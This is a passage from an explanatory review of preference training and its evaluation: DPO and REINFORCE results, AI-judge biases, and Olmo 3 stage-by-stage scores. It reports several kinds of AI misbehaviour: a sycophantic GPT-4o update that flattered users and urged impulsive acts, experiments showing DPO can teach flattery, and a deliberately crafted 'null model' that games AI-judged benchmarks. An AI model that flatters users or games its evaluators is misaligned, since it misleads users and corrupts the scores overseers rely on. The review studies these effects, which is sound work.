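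Results on the tests with known answers were mixed. TruthfulQA scores rose by 5 to 12 points, and MMLU scores stayed within 1.5 points of where they started. GSM8K scores fell by 13 to 19 points, which would be a serious loss for a general assistant.

Meng and colleagues suggest several causes for the drop. The training data or settings may have been unsuitable, or the test may have used a different chat template (the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's) from the one the model was trained with. They also suggest likelihood displacement, in which training on a correct and a wrong solution that differ in a single token, such as "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5", can make both less likely.

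An extra SFT term on the chosen answers, a common remedy for displacement, seems to limit both losses on GSM8K and gains on AlpacaEval 2. In the first experiment, the four methods with such a term lost at most 4.1 points on GSM8K and gained at most 5.3 on AlpacaEval 2, while the five without one lost 10 to 25 and gained 7.1 to 18.7. When Meng and colleagues added an SFT term to SimPO with ArmoRM's labels, GSM8K recovered from 55.7 to 64.1 and AlpacaEval 2 fell from 53.7 to 41.4. The term may have protected math performance simply by keeping the model closer to where it started.

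### How bad should the rejected answer be?

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that pairing the best answer with the worst stopped working well as the number of samples per prompt grew, even though the best answer in a larger pool should be better than the best of five. They sampled 200 answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, scored them with ArmoRM and calculated the mean and standard deviation of each prompt's scores. They then took the best answer, the worst, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They made a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings of these seven answers and trained four models on each dataset, which gave 84 policies. A smaller experiment repeated part of this with 400 samples.

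The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after DPO. The chosen answer is always the best in the pool, and SD stands for standard deviation.

| Samples per prompt | Rejected answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 23.8 |
| 2 | Worst | 31.9 |
| 5 | Worst | 45.2 |
| 200 | Worst | 43.1 |
| 200 | 2 SD below the mean | 48.1 |
| 400 | Worst | 42.0 |
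| 400 | 2 SD below the mean | 49.1 |
| 400 | 1 SD below the mean | 48.3 |
| 400 | Mean | 48.2 |
| 400 | 1 SD above the mean | 42.3 |
| 400 | 2 SD above the mean | 28.4 |

With 200 samples, replacing the worst answer in each pair with one two standard deviations below the mean raised the win rate from 43.1% to 48.1%. That is about three points higher than the 45.2% reached by the ordinary recipe with five samples, and it required 40 times as many answers. The five-sample recipe had itself added more than 21 points.

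The exact position of the rejected answer also seems less important than Xiao and colleagues suggest. With 400 samples, rejected answers from the mean down to two standard deviations below it gave almost the same result. The three scores differ by less than the standard deviation of about 1.4 points that Meng and colleagues report for the uncorrected win rates of similar models. Clear failures occurred only when the rejected answer was either the worst in the pool or almost as good as the chosen one.

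Xiao and colleagues turn this into a simple recipe. They sample many answers, choose the best, and reject the worst of five drawn at random. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for an answer two standard deviations below the mean. If the scores are normally distributed, it is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, while the worst of 200 is about 2.7 below. The recipe still works because rejected answers work well across a wide range of scores. Results also improved with a Skywork reward model in place of ArmoRM, up to a plateau.

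The worst of several hundred answers is probably defective, for example garbled or cut off. A policy can learn to avoid such answers without learning much about what separates a good answer from an ordinary one. Among the six datasets whose training loss Xiao and colleagues compare, best-over-worst pairs reached the lowest loss but did not produce the best model, which fits this explanation. Their own mathematical argument, that the learning signal fades as the gap between the two answers' reward-model scores widens, is weaker because it puts those scores into the DPO loss, which contains only the policy's log-ratios.

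Their results also raise doubts about the drop in math. They tested the same starting model on GSM8K:

| Experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, DPO, five samples, ArmoRM | 68.7 | 54.5 |
| Xiao and colleagues, DPO, five samples, ArmoRM | 75.1 | 76.9 |
| Xiao and colleagues, DPO, best of 200 samples, ArmoRM | 75.1 | 77.3 |

The first two rows describe nearly the same training, with the same prompts, reward model and sampling temperature, although the learning rates may have differed. Yet one group measured a loss of 14 points and the other a gain of almost two. The groups must have run the test differently, because their scores before training differ by more than six points even though both tested the same model with five worked examples in the prompt. Meng and colleagues' suspicion about chat templates therefore looks plausible,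 and at least part of the drop may reflect how the trained model responds to an unusual prompt format rather than a loss of mathematical ability. Confirming this would require rerunning both models under both test set-ups.

### Human labels and 70-billion-parameter models

Nvidia started from larger chat models and used human labels. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators compared the two answers to each prompt and rated one as slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both answers but couldn't call a tie. Filtering left 7,118 pairs and raised the weighted kappa for agreement from 0.489 to 0.878.

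Wang and colleagues built the reward model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in two stages. It first learned to predict human ratings of helpfulness from 0 to 4. It then learned from the comparisons with a version of the Bradley-Terry loss that uses the strength of each preference:

loss = −m · log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so the loss for a wrongly ranked pair is three times as large at the top of the scale as at the bottom. On the original RewardBench, training from scratch with the plain loss gave 91.5%, the weighted loss 92.7%, and the two stages together 93.7%. Moving the model's weights further in the direction the second stage had moved them raised this to 94.1%.

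They then trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct itself in several ways. DPO used the labelled pairs, whose answers came from other models. PPO and REINFORCE used only the prompts and the reward model. This version of REINFORCE samples four answers to each prompt and compares each score with the average of the other three. If the scores are 2, 1, 0 and −3, the average for comparison with the first answer is (1 + 0 − 3)/3, or about −0.67, so that answer counts as about 2.67 better than expected.

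| Test | Start | DPO | PPO | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 38.1 | 40.4 | 43.8 | 57.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 55.7 | 52.8 | 58.6 | 85.0 |
| MT-Bench | 8.22 | 8.66 | 8.74 | 8.98 |
| Characters per MT-Bench answer | 1,729 | 1,502 | 1,843 | 2,200 |
| MMLU | 82.2 | – | – | 82.4 |
| GSM8K | 91.6 | – | – | 90.9 |
| HumanEval | 80.5 | – | – | 83.5 |

Training on the same human judgements raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 19.5 points with REINFORCE but only 2.3 with DPO. On Arena-Hard, the DPO model scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. REINFORCE probably did better partly because it trains on the policy's own answers. But PPO does too and gained far less, so the algorithm and its settings also matter. Wang and colleagues suspect that PPO's extra network estimated the baseline poorly.

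DPO results also depended on how people gave their judgements. HelpSteer2, the older dataset, has separate ratings of the same answers, which Wang and colleagues converted into pairs. DPO on these pairs lowered the model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 38.1 to 32.6 and its Arena-Hard score from 55.7 to 47.7. Almost half of the pairs that people had rated equally helpful still had a consistent winner in direct comparisons, and converted ratings lose this information.

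For HelpSteer3-Preference, the same Nvidia group repeated the approach with a newer starting model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. They trained one reward model on English comparisons covering general, science and coding tasks, and another on comparisons in 13 other languages. They then used REINFORCE to train the starting model separately with each of these reward models and with the one from HelpSteer2-Preference. WildBench is another judged test, with 1,024 difficult prompts from real users.

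| Reward model | Its accuracy on RM-Bench (%) | Policy's Arena-Hard | Policy's MT-Bench | Policy's WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | – | 62.4 | 8.29 | 52.5 |
| English | 79.9 | 87.0 | 9.24 | 60.0 |
| Multilingual | 82.4 | 69.8 | 8.81 | 55.5 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 70.7 | 80.7 | 9.04 | 58.9 |

The most accurate reward model produced the smallest gains, a mismatch that Malik and colleagues and Razin and colleagues also found. One possible reason is that each policy trained on its reward model's own prompts. Another is that the English reward model was more biased toward long answers. When the wrong answer was longer, its accuracy dropped from 84.6% to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's dropped from 84.7% to 78.3%. A policy trained with the English model might therefore also score well with a judge that favors long answers.

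### Is the gain limited to judged tests?

Most of these results show large gains with AI judges and small changes in capability. But TruthfulQA and ARC scores rose in both experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and since both tests are multiple-choice, a judge's preference for a certain style can't explain the rise. The evidence on GSM8K conflicts. For the 70-billion-parameter REINFORCE model, MMLU and GSM8K scores moved by less than a point, and the three-point rise on HumanEval amounts to about five of its 164 problems.

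Those three tests also did not show a loss in the REINFORCE model, which Nvidia released as Nemotron. Its IFEval score dropped eight points in Lambert and colleagues' evaluation, which suggests that it had become worse at obeying exact constraints.

Small changes in knowledge make sense, because the policy writes all the answers itself and learns only which of them the reward model prefers.

On judged tests, finished models don't seem to gain less than SFT checkpoints when each learns from its own answers. Xiao and colleagues ran the five-sample recipe on both kinds of model. A rise from 7% to 16% isn't directly comparable with one from 24% to 45%, so the last column roughly converts the AlpacaEval 2 win rates into Elo points:

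| Starting model | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, SFT checkpoint | 7.5 | 16.6 | 156 |
| Mistral 7B, SFT checkpoint | 6.9 | 16.0 | 164 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.8 | 45.2 | 169 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 17.6 | 31.0 | 128 |

A strong model can reach a point where it learns little more from a fixed dataset, but on-policy pairs change as the model improves, because they compare its better answers with its own worse ones. The two released models may also have had less preference training than their names suggest. Meng and colleagues note that Meta and Mistral hadn't disclosed their full training procedures.

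All of these starting models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer instruct models may have been through longer preference and reinforcement-learning stages, which could leave less for another round to add. These gains are therefore a poor guide to how much a current model would improve.

Meng and colleagues trained their strongest model from Gemma-2-9B-it with SimPO and ArmoRM. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge, rose from 51.1% to 72.4%. Human votes are rarer than AI judgements in this work, but this model also has some from Chatbot Arena. It ranked 25th there, compared with 36th for the original Gemma model, and first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. People therefore also preferred the trained model, though the ranks don't show by how much.

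## Do higher preference scores mean more helpful answers?

The largest gains from preference data appear on tests where an AI judge picks the better of two answers. A model's win rate on such a test can rise because its answers are more useful, but also because they are longer, more neatly formatted, more flattering or more like the judge's own writing. Evidence exists for all four alternatives, though some of it is weak.

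### Length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the gain in early experiments came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter SFT models with PPO on three datasets: WebGPT (human judgements of long answers to questions), Stack (votes on technical questions) and RLCD (synthetic pairs of conversational replies). The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

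They then sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the reward model's scores within each band, before and after PPO. Without the bands, a model's average score could rise just because it wrote longer answers. Suppose, for example, that short answers always score 0 and long ones always score 1. If a model goes from writing long answers 10% of the time to 90%, its average reward rises from 0.1 to 0.9, even though its long answers score the same as before.

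On WebGPT, improvement within the bands made up only 2% of the total rise in reward. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the SFT model's answers were already close to the length limit.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what an answer says:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

With a target of 156 tokens, any 78-token answer scores 0.5. The table shows how often a simulated judge, built from 12 prompted OpenAI models, preferred each method's answers to those of the SFT model. The last column is for a method that involves no training and keeps the longest of eight answers sampled from the SFT model.

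| Dataset | PPO, learned reward | PPO, length-only reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230 tokens) | 56% (118 tokens) | 48% (141 tokens) |
| Stack | 58% (257 tokens) | 59% (252 tokens) | 57% (249 tokens) |
| RLCD | 63% (94 tokens) | 64% (98 tokens) | 52% (117 tokens) |

The reward models had learned from thousands of comparisons, but as training signals they did no better than counting tokens.

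But length alone didn't determine the judge's preferences. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers was longer than the average answer from length-only PPO, but it won much less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the policy from reaching the target length by repeating itself, so it learned to write more descriptive answers. Some of the extra length was therefore probably useful, but not all of it. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards during PPO cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the judge still preferred the shorter answers to those from standard PPO 49% of the time, so the extra 100 tokens made almost no difference to its preferences.

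Removing the length bias from the data was difficult. On WebGPT, the reward model's scores had a 0.72 correlation with answer length. Balancing the pairs by length eliminated this correlation, but the model's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

### Correcting for length after the vote

AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate comes from a regression with terms for the model, the length and the instruction. In full, the formula that Dubois and colleagues fit to the judge's verdicts is

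P = logistic( θ + φ · tanh(d/s) + ψ · γ )

Here θ is the model's quality relative to the baseline, d is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient φ measures how much length affects the verdicts on this model. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length counts for less. The last term describes how the model's performance varies with the instruction's difficulty, γ.

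Suppose θ is −0.4, φ is 0.8, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1), or 0.61. Without the last term, the sum is 0.21, which gives a win rate of 55%. Setting the length term to zero leaves −0.4 and a win rate of 40%, so the model appeared to beat the baseline only because its answer was longer.

The correction has changed real comparisons by as much. In March 2024, a Mistral model trained with DPO, which picked the best of 16 answers for each prompt, had a raw win rate of 34.9%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were less than half as long, had 15.8%. After the correction, the Mistral model scored 30.0% and GPT-4 scored 30.2%. Dubois and colleagues found that the models that fell most in rank were open models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

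Claude 2.1's corrected win rate still varies between 18.2% and 30.3% depending on whether it is asked to be concise or detailed. Part of that range may be deserved, since a detailed answer can contain more useful information, but the correction can't distinguish useful detail from padding. Developers can also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues raised GPT-4's score from 3.7% to 12.2% by cutting most of its answers to a few characters, even with a safeguard against this trick, and to 25.9% without the safeguard.

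*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) finds that LLM judges are still strongly affected by the length and order of the answers, although reasoning models such as o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are less so. Post-training may increase these biases. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two 7-billion-parameter model families through SFT and DPO and had each version judge pairs of short stories. Training made the models' judgments more affected by length and order.

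Length can't explain every gain, though. SimPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's corrected win rate by almost 19 points while making its answers slightly shorter.

### Style

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) argue that judges reward style in general, not only length. They had Arena-Hard's judge compare answers overall and on correctness, completeness, safety, style and conciseness. Across a set of models and four judges, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.96 with completeness, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and only 0.11 with conciseness.

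These correlations don't show that the judges ignored everything except style. A judge that likes an answer may rate it highly on every criterion, and better models tend to be both more correct and better written. Feuer and colleagues' second experiment is more direct. They took the answers of one DPO-trained model, changed them in one way at a time and had GPT-4o mini judge them again:

| Change to every answer | Loss in Arena-Hard score |
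|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

Reversing an important fact, for example by changing "always" to "never", can make an answer useless or harmful, yet the penalty for it was 13%, compared with 63% for making the answer short. Sarcasm deserves some penalty in an assistant, and an answer with one error may still be useful in other ways, but the gap between the penalties for errors and short answers is much harder to defend.

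The third experiment compared SFT checkpoints of Llama 3 8B before and after DPO on UltraFeedback. Feuer and colleagues combined 19 existing benchmarks with known answers into scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The table shows the changes in points:

| SFT data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
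| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

The changes in instruction following are within the margin of error of about 3.5 points. The Magpie checkpoint's judged score rose from 18.0 to 40.8, but on tests with known answers it clearly improved only in safety.

The loss of knowledge seems to depend on the training recipe. Djuhera and colleagues' Llama checkpoint gained about a point on MMLU from the Tülu 3 preference pairs, and Ivison and colleagues found almost no change in factual knowledge with UltraFeedback. But in their results, ratings of the answers changed much more than knowledge did.

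One argument for AI judges is that known-answer tests don't measure whether an explanation is clear, which people care about. Feuer and colleagues' own figures partly support this. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard's AI-judged scores had a correlation of 0.81 with human votes on Chatbot Arena, but only 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, two collections of known-answer tests. The human votes correlated more strongly with those tests, at 0.68 and 0.65. The figures are imprecise with only eight models, but they suggest that correctness affects the AI judge's scores less than it affects human votes.

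### A high score for no answer at all

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested how far an AI judge's score can depart from helpfulness. Their "null model" replies to every prompt with the same text, so it never answers anything.

| Test | Null model | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 83.0% | 82.6% |
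| MT-Bench | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The null model's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 76.9%. The regression that corrects for length made this result worse, raising the win rate by almost ten points because the model's text was short.

This was a deliberate attack, and preference training is unlikely to produce the same text by accident. Simpler constant replies, containing only self-praise or an instruction to choose them, won less than 1% of comparisons. The attack is weak evidence about whether an ordinary DPO model's score is accurate. But it does show that a score alone is not enough evidence, since reading a few of the null model's replies would have revealed a problem that its score did not.

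### When the judge is related to the data

GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, GPT-4o labelled the Tülu 3 pairs, and GPT-4 Turbo judges AlpacaEval 2. A model trained on one GPT model's preferences may score too high when another GPT model grades it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage* with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers. The three models that wrote the answers then judged these student models against each other.

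The leakage score measures how much better each student does when its own teacher is the judge. Suppose the GPT student beats the Gemini student 60% of the time when GPT-4o judges and 40% of the time when Gemini does. The GPT student's average win rate is 50%, and its win rate under GPT-4o is 20% higher than that. The Gemini student also wins 60% of the time under its own teacher, 20% above its average, so the leakage score, the mean of the two increases, is 20%.

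| Link between the judge and the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Judge wrote the SFT answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3–22.3% |
| A model from the same series as the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
| An older or newer series from the same company | 2.8% |
| Judge only labelled preference pairs for DPO | 5.2% |

These figures are for GPT-4o and Gemini. For two equally good students, a score of 23.6% means that each judge prefers its own student about 62% of the time, and the 5.2% for DPO means less than 53%. Students therefore picked up much less of the judge's taste from its labels than from its answers. This is reassuring for AI-labelled data, though many datasets also include answers from the labelling model. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, leakage after SFT was close to zero, so the effect also varies between models.

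The judges recognised their students' answers no better than chance. But a small classifier trained to tell the three students' answers apart was right 82% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of their teachers. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove these traces. Removing style reduced leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting reduced it to 9.8%. Telling the judge to avoid the bias didn't help.

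An earlier result suggests that leakage isn't the main source of the gains. Geng and colleagues' pairs came from small Qwen models and had no GPT labels, yet they raised the Tülu SFT checkpoint's AlpacaEval 2 score slightly more than the GPT-4o-labelled pairs did. The checkpoint had already learned from GPT-4o's answers, but it had done so before both runs.

Most research on the question finds that judges favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. Every judge placed its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average, and being told who wrote each answer did not explain the difference. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares judges with both human labels and unrelated judges, and finds the bias in most pairs of related models. An exception is *PADMÉ* (2026), which tests three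 models as judges of AI agents. One was more accurate when judging its own work, one was less accurate, and one was about as accurate as on other work, but the tasks also differed in difficulty.

This bias doesn't always change a ranking. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large judge the same five models. Mistral Large gave itself a 45.5% win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, while the other two judges gave it 32.7% and 28.2%. All three still ranked the models in the same order.

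Developers can avoid the most obvious conflict by leaving out judges from the same company as the tested model, as *CoEval* (2026) does. Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, because their mistakes overlap. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.174 between the errors of different judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

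n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When the correlation between judges is ρ = 0.174, a panel of five is equivalent to about three independent judges, and a panel of 20 to fewer than five. A panel of any size is equivalent to at most six.

### Agreeableness

Human feedback avoids the problem of related judges, but people also have biases. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

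OpenAI's first explanation, reproduced on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. Its second was that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI wrote that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

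Adding users' ratings to the reward can make a flattering answer score higher than a candid one, even if the original reward doesn't change. Suppose, as an invented example, that the original reward gives the candid answer 1.0 and the flattering one 0.4, while users' ratings give them 0.2 and 1.0. The candid answer scores higher, 0.84 to 0.52, if the ratings count for a fifth of the total, but the flattering one scores higher, 0.7 to 0.6, if they count for half.

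OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't stop the sycophantic ChatGPT update. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the usual offline evaluations missed the problem. Expert testers were told to check tone and style but not sycophancy, and some of them said the model seemed slightly "off". In A/B tests, which compared the new version with the old one, users responded well to the new version, and OpenAI released it. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* adds that ChatGPT's memory feature made the sycophancy stronger.

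The update combined several changes, so it wasn't a controlled experiment. Thumbs-up ratings also differ from the AI-labelled pairs in UltraFeedback. Still, real users' reactions favoured a model that its developer soon judged to be worse for them. People can enjoy an answer that agrees with them even if it doesn't help them, and they may not find out until much later.

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that compared teachers and critics, found controlled evidence that ordinary preference data rewards agreement. *Stylized user preference alignment with Direct Preference Optimization* (Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira, 2025) summarises their finding that both people and preference models favoured answers that matched a user's beliefs over accurate ones. Agreement was one of the best predictors of human preference.

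Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira, two Stanford students, tested an extreme preference for flattery. They used Gemma 3 12B to write sycophantic answers to UltraFeedback prompts and made these the chosen answers, keeping the original rejected ones. They ran DPO on this data, starting from an SFT checkpoint with half a billion parameters. Before DPO, the checkpoint beat the base model in 82% of comparisons scored by a reward model. Afterwards, it won 26%. An AI judge also gave the DPO model the lowest scores of all the versions they tested, including for factuality and relevance.

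The model is tiny, the win rates come from 50 examples, and the training settings differed from those for ordinary UltraFeedback. The experiment shows that DPO can teach flattery within 100 training steps, but not that typical datasets teach it. It also suggests that AI judges can recognise flattery when it replaces much of the answer. A milder form that keeps the useful content would be harder to detect.

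### What human raters prefer

Human comparisons also provide the best evidence that some of the gain is real. In *TUR-DPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of DPO, two raters compared models' answers with those of a strong baseline model on 200 dialogue items from HH-RLHF and 200 Reddit posts to be summarised.

| Training | Dialogue win rate | Summary win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.2% | 55.9% |
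| DPO | 64.7% | 60.5% |
| PPO | 67.9% | 63.7% |

With 200 items, each figure has a margin of error of about seven points, so DPO's lead over SFT on either task could be due to chance. But both methods outperformed SFT on both tasks, and chance is less likely to explain all four gains.

When people judged dialogue, DPO's gain amounted to about 48 Elo points and PPO's to about 73. With an AI judge, Mahadik and colleagues' best DPO setting scored 176 points above SFT. The human-judged gains are noticeably smaller, though the models and data differ too much for a direct comparison. *TUR-DPO* also reports that AI judges sometimes rewarded fluent claims with little support, which people marked down, especially when the subject was obscure. Feuer and colleagues produced this same weakness on purpose.

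People also preferred InstructGPT to its SFT baseline, and Meng and colleagues' Gemma model rose in the Chatbot Arena ranking after preference training. The Gemma result is closer to current practice because a reward model, rather than people, ranked the training pairs. Arena visitors had not designed that reward model and voted on answers to their own questions, so the improvement doesn't only reflect an AI judge's scoring.

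Voters who can't see a model's name can still be influenced by its style. The regression that Dubois and colleagues use to correct for length can also include other features, such as lists, and the Arena has applied the same idea to human votes by adding terms for formatting. The corrected ranking estimates which model visitors would prefer if the answers looked alike. As with length, this correction can discount some real help, because a list of steps is often easier to follow than a paragraph.

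### What a convincing test would include

The basic test compares an SFT checkpoint with the same checkpoint after preference training, on the same new prompts. A model trained with Singhal and colleagues' length-only reward would be a useful third. If it wins as often as the model trained on real preferences, the latter has learned little from the labels beyond length. SFT on the chosen answers would show whether the comparisons add anything to training on those answers alone.

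AI judges can still do much of the evaluation if they come from companies that supplied neither the answers nor the labels, and if they are shown each pair in both orders. Their scores should be reported alongside results from a test with known answers. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of online DPO, includes such a test because judged gains can depend on which model labels the pairs and which model grades the answers. A researcher could also repeat Feuer and colleagues' experiment on a new judge by inserting errors into good answers and checking whether the score falls by a sensible amount.

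An evaluation needs enough human raters to detect a realistic gain. If people truly prefer the trained model 60% of the time, about 200 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If they prefer it 55% of the time, the same chance requires nearly 800. Raters also need time and tools to check facts, since Liu and colleagues found that human labels were far more valuable when annotators could look things up.

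Measuring sycophancy requires prompts designed to test for it. One simple method is to ask a factual question twice, first neutrally and then with the user stating a wrong belief, and count how often the model abandons a correct answer. OpenAI had no such test for its April update.

Ratings that people give right after reading an answer don't measure whether the advice worked. To test that, researchers would need to have people use the answers for a task, such as fixing a broken spreadsheet or filing a form, without telling them which model they had. They could then compare how many people succeeded and how long they took. Padding or flattery would no longer raise a model's score.

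## Where does preference data fit beside verifiable rewards and checklists?

Preference training is usually one stage among several, and the next stage often uses rewards that need no preference labels. A program can compare a math answer with the known solution, or run code against tests, and reinforcement learning can use the result as the reward. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If it works well enough, a developer might not need preference pairs. The Olmo 3 models, from December 2025, are useful for checking this because the Allen Institute for AI published their scores after each stage.

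### What each stage added to Olmo 3

Olmo 3 has Think models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models, which answer directly. Both are trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The SFT data for the 7B Think model has about 2.3 million examples, many of them written by the open reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

By the end of SFT, further imitation no longer helped. *Olmo 3* describes continuing SFT on a development version of the 7B model, using the chosen answers in Dolci Think DPO, which Qwen3 32B wrote. The average over ten tests fell from 70.3 to 64.5, and every score dropped. DPO on the same answers, each paired with a much worse one from Qwen3 0.6B, raised the average from 70.3 to 72.9. The team had built the pairs to improve the model after imitation stopped helping, following the delta learning hypothesis.

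The team suspects that the new answers were worse than the ones the model had already learned from. Qwen3 32B was stronger than the checkpoint, averaging 83.2 and beating it on all ten benchmarks. But the team had checked much of the SFT data more strictly, for example by keeping only code that passed its tests. Switching to another model's way of reasoning may also do some harm in itself.

The released 7B Think model scored as follows after each stage. IFBench is like IFEval but uses different constraints, and ZebraLogic has logic puzzles.

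| Test | SFT | DPO | Final, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| ZebraLogic | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

DPO accounts for nearly all of the gain in programming, most of the gain on AlpacaEval 2, and the gain in competition math. The average of the two AIME years rose from 63.6 to 68.7 with DPO, then fell to 68.1 with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning accounts for all of the gain in following precise instructions, which DPO had slightly worsened, and most of the gain on logic puzzles. It also more than made up for an earlier two-point loss on MATH.

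The AlpacaEval gain from DPO is less certain than it appears in the table. When Liu and colleagues tested the same Olmo checkpoints for their report on Instella-MoE, the score fell by 1.5 points in the DPO stage instead of rising by 6.7.

### Rewards that a program can check

The last training stage of Olmo 3 is based on GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. A math answer earns 1 if it matches the reference solution and 0 if it doesn't. Code earns a reward for passing tests, and an answer to a prompt with constraints earns 1 only if it meets all of them.

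If all of the policy's attempts at a problem are correct, they all earn the average reward, and the policy learns nothing from the problem. This is the extreme case of the low reward variance that Razin and colleagues studied. For the 7B Think model, the Olmo team therefore removed prompts that the starting checkpoint solved in more than 62.5% of attempts. During training, they also dropped any group of answers with identical rewards.

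Style alone can't earn a verifiable reward, but many everyday requests have no answer that a program could check. Training only on checkable constraints can also make ordinary answers worse. When the team ran reinforcement learning on IFEval-type prompts alone, AlpacaEval scores fell as IFEval scores rose. The final mix avoids most of this trade-off in the 7B Think model. About a fifth of its 105,000 prompts are general chat, for which Qwen3 32B, as a judge, scores each answer between 0 and 1, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer. The last stage therefore doesn't rely only on verifiable rewards, and the judge may be why AlpacaEval scores stay high.

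The large IFEval gain also needs qualification, because some constraints in the training prompts come from IFEval itself. IFBench is the fairer test, since its constraints were new to the model. The model's score there rose by 13.3 points, so it learned something more general about obeying constraints.

The other Olmo models show a less comfortable pattern. Each cell gives the scores after SFT, after DPO and at the end:

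| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 43.9 → 50.6 → 52.1 | 77.9 → 75.9 → 88.2 | 57.6 → 62.7 → 64.6 |
| Think 32B | 69.1 → 78.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 80.6 → 89.0 | 66.2 → 70.7 → 72.5 |
| Instruct 7B | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 | 81.7 → 82.0 → 85.6 | 7.2 → 20.4 → 32.5 |
| Instruct 32B | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 | 87.7 → 87.3 → 88.8 | 8.2 → 23.3 → 57.9 |

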